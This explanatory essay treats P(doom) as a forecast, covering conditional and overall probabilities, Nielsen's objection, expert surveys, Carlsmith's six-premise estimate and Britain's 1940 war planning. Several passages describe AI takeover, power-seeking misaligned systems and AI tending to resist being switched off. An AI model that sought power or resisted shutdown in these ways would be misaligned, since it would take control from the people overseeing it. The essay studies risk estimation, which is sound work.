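# P(doom) as a forecast: assigning a probability to AI catastrophe when human choices can change the outcome

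## What is P(doom), and what is the objection to it?

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An example of the second is a world in which some people survive but have permanently lost any say in what happens to them. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his P(doom) below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, has put his above 95%. People also differ over which event they mean and by what date. Some critics think assigning any number is a mistake, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Defenders answer that people estimate the chances of outcomes that depend on human decisions all the time.

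### Probability for something that happens once

One meaning of probability is long-run frequency, as when a fair die lands on six in about a sixth of thousands of throws. That meaning has no obvious use for an event that can happen only once. If your sister is offered a job in another city, she will decide once, so there is no long series of similar decisions to count. You may still think she is more likely than not to go, and you may put the chance at 60%. That figure is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. One rough way to find yours is to ask what you would pay for a ticket worth £1 if she goes and nothing if she stays. At a credence of 0.6, a fair price is 60p.

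P(doom) is a credence in this sense. Someone who answers "20%", as *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of some set of comparable cases. Nor, despite the fatal ring of the word, is the figure the chance that catastrophe is *inevitable*. It is just the chance that catastrophe happens. (Whether anyone can check a credence about an unrepeatable event is a further problem.)

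Your estimate for your sister probably hangs on other things. Perhaps you think she will almost certainly go if the employer lets her work from home two days a week, and will probably stay otherwise. These are conditional probabilities: the probability of an outcome given that something else is true. In symbols, the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

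Say 0.9 if the employer agrees and 0.3 if not, with even odds on the employer agreeing. Weighting each case by its own probability gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The 0.6 is an overall probability, a credence that already accounts for how people are likely to act, including in response to danger. Part of it is your estimate of what your sister will freely choose to do.

The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05 if the major powers sign a strict treaty on AI and 0.40 if they don't, and gives the treaty a 0.2 chance. Her overall probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.33. Ben thinks treaties are useless and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.33 with or without one. Ana and Ben would report the same P(doom), though Ana believes a treaty would cut the danger to an eighth of what it would otherwise be and Ben believes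 it would do nothing. Much of the dispute over the term arises because people with the same P(doom) can disagree this much about whether action would help.

### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The earliest known use of the term is in a May 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, a forum for essays about reasoning and AI. Tyler was not an alarmist, and in another comment the following year he advised readers who wanted to know p(DOOM) not to ask the organisation now called MIRI, because it was raising money to save the world from doom.

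Few uses of the expression are recorded between then and late 2021, when MIRI hosted a series of long written conversations among alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). A LessWrong reader searching for early uses found that one participant, Rohin Shah, had used it there, though it may already have been circulating in private. The last log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), illustrates the disagreements that people would later reduce to a number. Yudkowsky wrote that we should expect an existential catastrophe "by default". Shah was more hopeful, for three reasons. He thought that partial safety measures might raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal, and that AI systems might turn out to have good enough goals without much special effort. He also expected some coordination among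 developers to avoid the riskiest steps, so his estimate already included a prediction about human choices.

The term reached the general public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, began to warn publicly about where AI was heading. Bengio gave a figure of about 20% in July. The term already had a well-known opponent when the journalist Kevin Roose introduced it to New York Times readers that December as Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

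### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen is a physicist known for his work in quantum computing. He also wrote a widely read introduction to neural networks and took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, from September 2023, takes the form of an imaginary interview. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. When the interviewer asks whether ASI poses an existential risk, Nielsen says yes. He has no strong feelings about the size of the risk, except that it is large enough to take very seriously. When the interviewer then asks for his probability of doom, he calls the concept "badly misleading".

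His main reason is that the outcome depends on choices humanity can still make. Some choices would make doom extremely unlikely, while others would make it almost inevitable within decades. He notes that humanity could probably bring about doom in that time even without ASI, through nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. He thinks the task is to work out which choices lead to flourishing and then make them.

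Nielsen's second complaint comes from routinely hearing people at AI companies use the term fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no effect on the outcome. They are among the last people who should talk that way. He therefore calls "probability of doom" a *conceptual hazard*, meaning a concept that may lead people into mistakes merely because they use it. He sees one use for it, as marketing, because a very high or very low figure from a respected person may make others stop and wonder why. But he dislikes concepts that are good for marketing and bad for understanding, because he expects them to cause shared confusion and eventually shared errors in action.

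Nielsen explains in the same essay why the fatalism bothers him so much. He grew up expecting nuclear war, and his teachers were gloomy about overpopulation, acid rain and the ozone hole. Several of those fears faded because people acted. His clearest example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. He came to see a kind of hubris in pessimism, in which people go from "my friends and I know of no solution" to "there is no solution".

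In terms of the treaty example, Nielsen states the conditional probabilities: doom is nearly certain given some choices and very improbable given others. He declines to weight the choices by how likely people are to make them and add up the result. Stopping there is natural if the aim is to decide what to do, but odd if the aim is to predict what will happen. He also makes related forecasts. He thinks humanity will likely build ASI within three decades, "absent a disaster or a major effort at slowdown", and whether anyone makes such an effort is up to people.

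### The reply on LessWrong

One reader replied to Nielsen on LessWrong, arguing that humanity's ability to affect something does not make it bad to have a credence in it. The reader compared asking for P(doom) to asking whether it looks as though "we" will win the war, or whether a new coronavirus will overwhelm the country's hospitals. Both questions are clearly worth asking, even though the outcomes depend heavily on what people choose.

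This answer to the claim that choice rules out probability seems to me hard to reject, and your sister's job offer makes the same point on a smaller scale. I am less sure that the two analogies are good, and another commenter in the thread soon attacked them. The commenter first thought that winning a war is more or less a yes-or-no matter, that a pandemic is a matter of degree, and that the arrival of powerful AI is further from a coin flip than either. On reflection, even war did not seem binary to the commenter, because the details of a peace settlement shape the lives of the people under it. The commenter thought the possible outcomes of AI vary even more, differing in whose values shape the future, how faithfully they do so, and whether a few moments or a few actors settle everything. The commenter complained that people who picture a "doomcoin" in the air and argue about the odds of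 heads will never get round to discussing these differences.

The first commenter took the opposite view. War has an almost continuous range of outcomes, from annihilation to total victory, with some negotiated settlement more likely than not, while AI outcomes fall into a few clusters. The commenter considered the most likely cluster to be total victory for AI systems whose goals are nothing like ours. A less likely one is victory for "near-miss" systems, whose goals resemble ours closely enough that the result is noticeably better or worse than extinction. The last is human victory, in several varieties.

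Neither side offered much evidence. The lumpy picture rests on the assumption that one party ends up in complete control, which many who worry about AI would dispute. The commenter defended it mainly by saying that people who had thought seriously about the matter would agree. But the disagreement matters less than the thread suggests, because a threshold can turn a continuous range into a yes-or-no event. Rainfall varies continuously, for example, and forecasters still give the chance of more than ten millimetres. The resulting probability carries no information about what happens on either side of the threshold, and a vague threshold makes the event vague too. "Drastic loss of potential" is fairly vague. The critic therefore has a reason to ask for more than one number, but not to think the single number meaningless.

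### Incoherent, ambiguous or harmful?

Arguments about P(doom) often combine three objections that need different answers: that a credence in doom is incoherent, that the term is ambiguous, and that stating the number does harm.

The incoherence charge is that nobody can meaningfully have a probability for an outcome that people are still free to change. If that were right, P(doom) would be meaningless however carefully it was worded, and so would forecasts of elections and wars. The LessWrong reply addresses this charge, but Nielsen probably never made it. He called the concept misleading rather than meaningless, and his later work also suggests that he does not think it incoherent. In his 2025 talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argued that the underlying danger is the power ASI will confer, whoever controls it. In a postscript, he said he was afraid that many people working on alignment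 at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, "more likely", though he desperately hoped he was wrong. Saying that an activity made extinction more likely means comparing the probability of extinction with and without that activity, which makes no sense if extinction has no probability.

Nielsen's January 2026 talk, *Which Future?*, puts more emphasis on choice and rejects the idea that technology unfolds along a fixed path. He argues that almost all possible technologies will never exist, so it matters a great deal which ideas and institutions guide the search. He would rather ask how vulnerable the world is, and how to make it less so, than whether a cheap technology capable of ending humanity can be found. Yet he also calls it "very likely" that ASI will discover such "recipes for ruin", which is a forecast about what people will build and what they will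 use it to look for. Neither talk repeats or withdraws the 2023 objection to P(doom). The 2025 talk does give a separate reason for caution about numbers. Climate scientists eventually had detailed physical models to argue over, but the study of ASI is still at the stage of toy models, and a system far cleverer than its makers may do things they cannot foresee. This concern is about the quality of the evidence, so it would remain even if people had no choices left to make.

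The objection that P(doom) is ambiguous is much easier to accept. *taboo p doom*, a short LessWrong post, objects that the term covers both literally everyone dying and a future in which everyone who is born lives very well but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it might have had. Most people would not think of the second as doom. It is a disaster mainly for total utilitarians, who measure a future by the sum of well-being in it and so count every happy life that never begins as a loss. Another ambiguity bears directly on Nielsen's point. Some speakers may mean the overall probability of catastrophe, while others mean the probability *if nobody does anything about it*, a conditional probability that is usually higher. A listener who mistakes the conditional figure for the overall one will be too pessimistic about what people can do. Speakers can avoid both ambiguities by saying what their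 number refers to.

Nielsen's remaining objection, that P(doom) does harm, is his strongest. The error he has in mind is to treat the figure like the chance of an earthquake and conclude that what governments do makes no difference. Someone who hears only Ana's "33%" may make this error, even though her figure includes her guess about what governments will do. The conclusion doesn't follow, but nothing in the figure rules it out, since Ben, who thinks a treaty would make no difference, reports the same one. Despite his pessimism, Yudkowsky also wishes people would stop exchanging these figures, according to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*.

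There is little evidence about how often people make this error. Nielsen reports what he kept hearing at AI companies but doesn't say from whom or from how many people. His critic on LessWrong reported the reverse, that much of the harm comes from people whose P(doom) is too *low*. They assume that things will probably work out, so they keep making AI more powerful, or they build up their own status and avoid doing anything drastic. The commenter allowed that this conduct might be defensible if the true chance of doom were 5%, but not if doom will happen unless many people recognize the danger and work hard to prevent it. In the commenter's view, asking for a number is a quick way to find out which of these situations someone thinks we are in. Both observations could easily be accurate. One engineer might give up after hearing a high figure and another might relax after hearing a low one,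 and neither reaction would delay the next model.

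## What does a stated P(doom) refer to?

A quoted P(doom) usually leaves open which event the speaker means, by when it would have to happen, and what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, at 46%. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In lectures in Toronto the week before, he had put the chance near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). His views have moved, but the figures are also answers to different questions.

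### Which event?

The 46% comes from Christiano's April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years, whether or not AI systems had taken over. Any of the three could be called his P(doom), but a list with one number per person includes only one.

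Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six milestones, including a point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), a visible takeover, and the death of every human. Years could separate these milestones, and the earlier ones could happen without everyone dying. People might also pass the point of no return without noticing.

Even when philosophers define doom carefully, others would disagree about which outcomes count. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include three: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world that AI systems govern but in which people still largely run their own private lives. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of humanity's potential would call that world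 doom.

Looser wording is more common. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this remark as evidence of the danger. An event could fit Amodei's description without being an existential catastrophe if it left survivors able to rebuild.

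The vagueness of "doom" also affects who seems to disagree with whom. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it. The two groups disagreed less when the questions covered the next thousand years and included a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a large fall in human well-being or population. Part of their apparent disagreement about AI was therefore about which outcomes would occur and how soon.

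### By when?

The probability that something happens by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. Published estimates for AI catastrophe cover periods ending in 2070, in 2100, a century from now or, in the case of Cappelen and colleagues, a few thousand years from now. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts give no date.

Christiano's figures from November show why that matters. If the chance of a takeover were 10% in each of three successive years, the chance of one within the three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The longer period alone would therefore raise his estimate from 10% to about 27%, and the rest of the increase to 50% must come from the condition he attached, an expectation that the danger will grow each year, or both.

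His 46%, by contrast, covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so it doesn't indicate when, or whether, anyone will build it. A reader who thinks powerful AI is two centuries away could accept the figure and still see almost no chance of catastrophe by 2100.

### What will people do?

Assumptions about human action are harder to spot, since speakers often leave them out altogether. The sum in the treaty example can take any number of possible responses. Write D for the catastrophe and let a stand for a course of action that people might take. Then

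P(D) = Σ P(a) · P(D | a),

where Σ means that we work out the product for each course of action and add the results. The courses must not overlap, and between them they must cover everything people might do.

Suppose Clara gives a 20% chance that the leading developers pause, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% with a pause and 30% without one. Her total is

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25.

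David, like Ben with the treaty, thinks a pause would make no difference. He puts the risk at 25% either way, so he reports the same total as Clara. Suppose that talks between governments go well, and Clara and David both raise their estimate of the chance of a pause to 60%. Clara's total becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15, while David's stays at 0.25. Clara's P(doom) has dropped by ten percentage points although nobody has learned anything new about the safety of AI systems.

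An overall probability always lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest of the conditional ones. Clara's could be anything from 5% to 30%, depending on her opinion of governments and companies. (Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause would need her two conditional figures more than her total.)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is unusually explicit about what his numbers mean. In *The Precipice* (2020) he puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in six from all causes together. These are overall probabilities, which already allow for the response he expects as the dangers become plainer. He writes that estimates assuming business as usual, with concern and spending stuck at their present level, would have been substantially higher but would have overstated the chance that catastrophe actually happens. He compares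 the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before anyone pulls the trigger. If both bullets stayed in, the risk from all causes would be two in six, or one in three. The comparison gives no separate figure for AI, so doubling Ord's one in ten would only be a guess at his "business as usual" risk from AI.

In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, Rohin Shah, the more hopeful party in the 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky, gave a conditional probability. He put about a 90% chance on AI systems not causing an existential catastrophe by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists, people who give special weight to the long-term future. His figure for such a catastrophe was therefore about 10%, but under an assumption quite unlike business as usual, because it removes the extra work of one small community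 and leaves everyone else free to react. Shah expected ordinary developers to find and fix faults in their systems because faulty systems are bad products. He presumably thought the longtermists' work did some good, so his overall probability would have been below 10%.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This doesn't imply that everyone will probably die, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop anyone from building it. A reader who fully accepts the argument but thinks there is a 70% chance of an effective ban should have a P(doom) of about 30%. When a list puts Yudkowsky above 95%, it is usually unclear whether the figure is his overall probability of doom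 or his probability if somebody builds superintelligence. The two are close only if he thinks somebody will almost certainly build it.

Christiano gave both an overall estimate and a conditional one in a single answer. His 10% for the coming year was his overall judgement. He then added that the risk is significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them down much. The condition easily gets lost or altered in retelling. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports both remarks, but its headline includes only the first. EconoTimes gives the 50% as the chance of a takeover over three years if companies take no proactive steps. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as the chance that things end disastrously "if we press ahead as fast as we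 can", with no date. The conditions in these two accounts of the 50% are not quite the same, and neither are the outcomes.

### Estimates in several steps

Some researchers avoid part of the ambiguity by breaking the estimate into steps and publishing a probability for each. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. To estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

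| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best people at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, yet are still attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
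| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall figure to above 10%.

This is an overall probability. The table shows that human choices affect it through the incentives to build, decisions to deploy, and especially the fifth premise, where the 40% allows for people noticing the damage and stopping it. The steps also allow a comparison between Carlsmith and people who condition on advanced AI. If the first two premises, which together come to 52%, are assumed true, his chance of catastrophe rises to about 10%. That is still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect once superintelligence exists. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent, but most of it seems to be disagreement about how hard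 it is to make AI safe and how well people would react.

A well-known weakness of multiplying is that each added premise lowers the product, making it too low unless the author raises the later probabilities to account for the earlier premises being true. For instance, if misaligned systems are already doing enormous damage, people have evidently failed to control them several times, so the probability that they fail again should be higher.

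Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers may keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful AI may have goals that give it no reason to destroy us. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of their four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier stories having failed.

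They try several sets of numbers. Giving each story a 10% chance yields a P(doom) of about 66%, 50% yields 6.25%, and 90% yields 0.01%. A range of 5% to 25% for each story yields a P(doom) between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower end as 24%, which is an arithmetic error.) So moderate disagreement about each story can lead to large disagreement about P(doom).

The ban story bears most directly on Nielsen's objection because it makes a collective human choice a factor in P(doom). One of the invented characters has most faith in a ban and gives it a 30% chance, with 5% for scientific barriers, 20% for harmless goals and 10% for detection. Multiplying the chances that each fails gives a P(doom) of 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. If the same character ruled out a ban, the 0.7 would become 1 and P(doom) would rise by about 20 points, to 68%.

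Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban is likely. Many parties would have to agree that AI threatens everyone's existence, each would gain by carrying on while the others stopped, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years. They think a P(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Even someone who gives an 80% chance to scientific barriers or a ban would have to be more than 75% confident that we could live with extremely powerful AI to get below 5%, because 0.2 × 0.25 is 5%. But their case against such confidence depends a good deal on the length of the period. They argue that small risks from many systems add up over millennia, and that brief periods when danger exceeds safety will eventually be fatal. Someone could accept all this and still put the risk before 2100 well under 5%.

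### What have surveys asked?

Lists of famous people's numbers mix all these kinds of estimate. In a survey, respondents at least see the same wording. The largest is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reproduces its main question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer of the 1,321 people who got this question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The question names a compound event but sets no deadline and no condition about what people do, so a respondent who took it literally would have given an overall probability for all time.

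The survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, which allows a rough test of how much the wording matters. When the question limited the event to the next hundred years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell slightly, to 14.4%. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI, the median doubled to 10%. But losing control is only one of the ways AI advances might cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the probability of the outcome by any route. Because the groups were random, the most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. The median is therefore not a very precise measure of how likely respondents think the outcome is.

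Another question in the same survey did include a condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, assuming someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. That condition covers only the technology, not whether governments regulate it or companies handle it carefully.

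Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he read the questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics also declined, the results overstate concern in the field. In response to a related worry, AI Impacts notes that at least 95% of participants answered the questions mentioning extinction. This is reassuring about participants, but the figure excludes people like Dietterich, who never started the survey.

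In an open-ended survey of AI researchers, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% were most worried about existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for human extinction, because someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about surveillance or job losses, which seem far more likely and much nearer.

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard book talk by Soares, but added a clause telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most of the gap between these answers and the researchers' 5% probably has little to do with the added clause. The audience had chosen to attend a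 talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they picked from ranges instead of writing in a number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these differences and say that the clause may also have pushed answers up. Measuring its effect would require giving the two wordings to random halves of one audience.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined its terms more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022 with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as forecasts. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and the deadline was 2100. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%,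 and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts' median was therefore four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and their extinction median was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament as having produced roughly 3%, which is only the experts' figure. The two groups' forecasts barely converged after months of argument, and later checks on their short-range forecasts have provided a little evidence about which group to trust.

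In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied the beliefs behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a short passage about AI. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and those who did also tended to think that AI systems will remain tools without goals of their own and that the risks are overstated. People who count on being able to turn AIs off will expect almost any human response to work, which directly affects their estimates of P(D | a).

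Field also found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that better explanation might change their minds, but people who already find the danger plausible may also be more likely to read about it. The survey had a 10% response rate and included only about ten safety researchers, so it is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common they are.

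Newer surveys have begun to put conditions in the questions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and for one in which it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians:

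| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The pace of progress depends partly on human choices, but it isn't a policy. Both rows still include the experts' guesses about how people would respond, and their written reasons show that these guesses differed. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is the probability of a human choice, P(a), but the risk figures are not conditional on that choice.

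Late in 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years under two assumptions about what people do to reduce them. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the two assumptions. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices and add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five were still above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the concentration of power, though none of the 24 fell below 5%.

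These answers resemble Clara's more than David's, since the experts clearly thought that ordinary precautions would help. But the figures give the risk under each course of action, not the chance that people will take it, so they yield no overall probability. They also aren't estimates of doom, because "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, $100 billion in damage is enough only for a "major harm event", to which the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, while a "catastrophe" would have to kill some 800 million people. Reporting both surveys' figures as the chance of "AI catastrophe" would therefore equate events of very different sizes.

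Even perfect agreement on a number would not settle what it refers to. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among researchers. The models probably learned from much the same text, so their estimates are hardly independent. Like the researchers, they answered a question with no deadline and no stated assumption about human action.

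### A forecast that states its condition

It is easy to state the assumption clearly. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its predictions sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human ones without AI. All of them think this point will probably come in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urge the industry to pause, or at least to slow down a great deal.

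A forecaster can consistently predict an arrival date and campaign to postpone it, because the forecast covers only the case in which the campaign fails. The overall probability could be quite different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the system a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so arrival in 2027 is slightly unlikely overall, even though it is likely without a slowdown. A newspaper that reported the 60% without its condition would misstate the forecast.

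The condition also makes disagreements easier to locate. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of such a system in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below, and he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He treats collective action to slow development as a separate possibility that would push the dates back. So he disagrees with Lifland and colleagues mainly about how fast the technology will advance if nobody slows it down, and they can argue about that without first agreeing on what governments will do.

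## How have governments estimated the outcome of wars they could still influence?

In late May 1940, with France close to defeat, the British government had to decide whether it could fight on alone. Its ministers were asking much the same question that the LessWrong commenter compared to P(doom), whether "we" will win the war, and few people had more influence over the outcome.

### Britain in May 1940

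Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, asked the heads of the army, navy and air force about the prospects of continuing the war against Germany and probably Italy, according to The National Archives' *Vital words of hope, 26 May 1940*. Their answer, dated 25 May 1940, was the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality*, in which the eventuality was the fall of France.

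Britain's Chiefs of Staff made a series of conditional judgements and gave no overall odds. They did not think Britain could continue the war "with any chance of success" unless the United States chose to give it full economic and financial support. Even with that support, avoiding defeat would depend on whether civilian morale survived the bombing, whether enough imports got through, and whether Britain could resist invasion. All of this depended mainly on fighter aircraft. The Chiefs thought it "impossible to say" whether the country could hold out in all circumstances.

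Other conditions were within the government's control. The Chiefs thought Britain was unlikely to hold out while its civil defences kept their "quasi-peacetime organisation", but believed it could if the country organised itself properly. They made fourteen recommendations to carry out at once, whatever happened in France, including getting fighters and destroyers from America, stopping luxury imports and interning all enemy aliens. Their gloomy forecast was a reason to change the condition it depended on.

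Between 26 and 28 May the War Cabinet argued over whether to explore a negotiated peace through Mussolini, as the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted. To decide, ministers needed to know Britain's chances if it fought on. An overall probability of British survival that factored in the chance of Halifax winning the debate would not have helped them.

The Chiefs finished a second, shorter paper late on 26 May. They wrote that Germany had "most of the cards", and that the real test was whether the morale of the forces and the public would make up for German advantages in numbers and material. They added, "We believe it will," a forecast about how millions of people would behave under bombing.

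The historian Sebastian Cox, introducing a reprint of the first paper, credits the Chiefs of Staff Committee with foreseeing much of the war, including Italy's entry, American support and Britain's survival under air attack. But many of the details were badly wrong. The Chiefs put German air strength at 5,500 front-line aircraft, about twice as many as Germany deployed in the Battle of Britain. They assumed that Spain and Portugal would come under enemy control, and they expected Germany to have trouble replacing its equipment by the middle of 1941, when it invaded the Soviet Union. They did not foresee that invasion, or the part that armies would play in Germany's defeat. Britain did hold out, but the paper contained so many errors that its correct prediction is only weak evidence that the method was good.

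### Roosevelt's one in three

In the summer of 1940, Franklin Roosevelt was estimating Britain's chances in the war while he was also the person who would decide on American support. James Farley, who chaired the Democratic Party and sat in Roosevelt's cabinet, recalls in *Jim Farley's Story* that he visited the president at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and asked about the chances of Britain holding out. Roosevelt answered, "about one in three".

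The figure comes from the memory of Farley, who was not a neutral witness. The conversation was mostly about Roosevelt's plan to run for a third term, which Farley opposed, and he published his account after they had fallen out and Roosevelt had died. But he mentions the odds only in passing and had no obvious reason to invent them. The historian David Reynolds, who told the broadcaster Laurence Rees about the remark, dates it to early July. Churchill was then asking for fifty old American destroyers, and Reynolds thinks Roosevelt hesitated partly out of real doubt that Britain would survive. Reynolds also thinks Roosevelt's instinct was that Britain would probably survive, which is hard to reconcile with odds of one in three. Perhaps Roosevelt's opinion changed from week to week, as most people's did that summer.

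Farley doesn't record whether the figure assumed American help. Suppose Roosevelt agreed with the Chiefs that Britain had no chance without it. If he was certain to help, one in three was Britain's chance with American aid. If he thought it a toss-up whether he would help, the same figure implies a two-in-three chance with aid, since 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. The second reading makes a much better case for sending the destroyers. (The supposition is a little too simple, because the Chiefs were writing about continuing the war successfully, and getting through the summer might have taken less help.)

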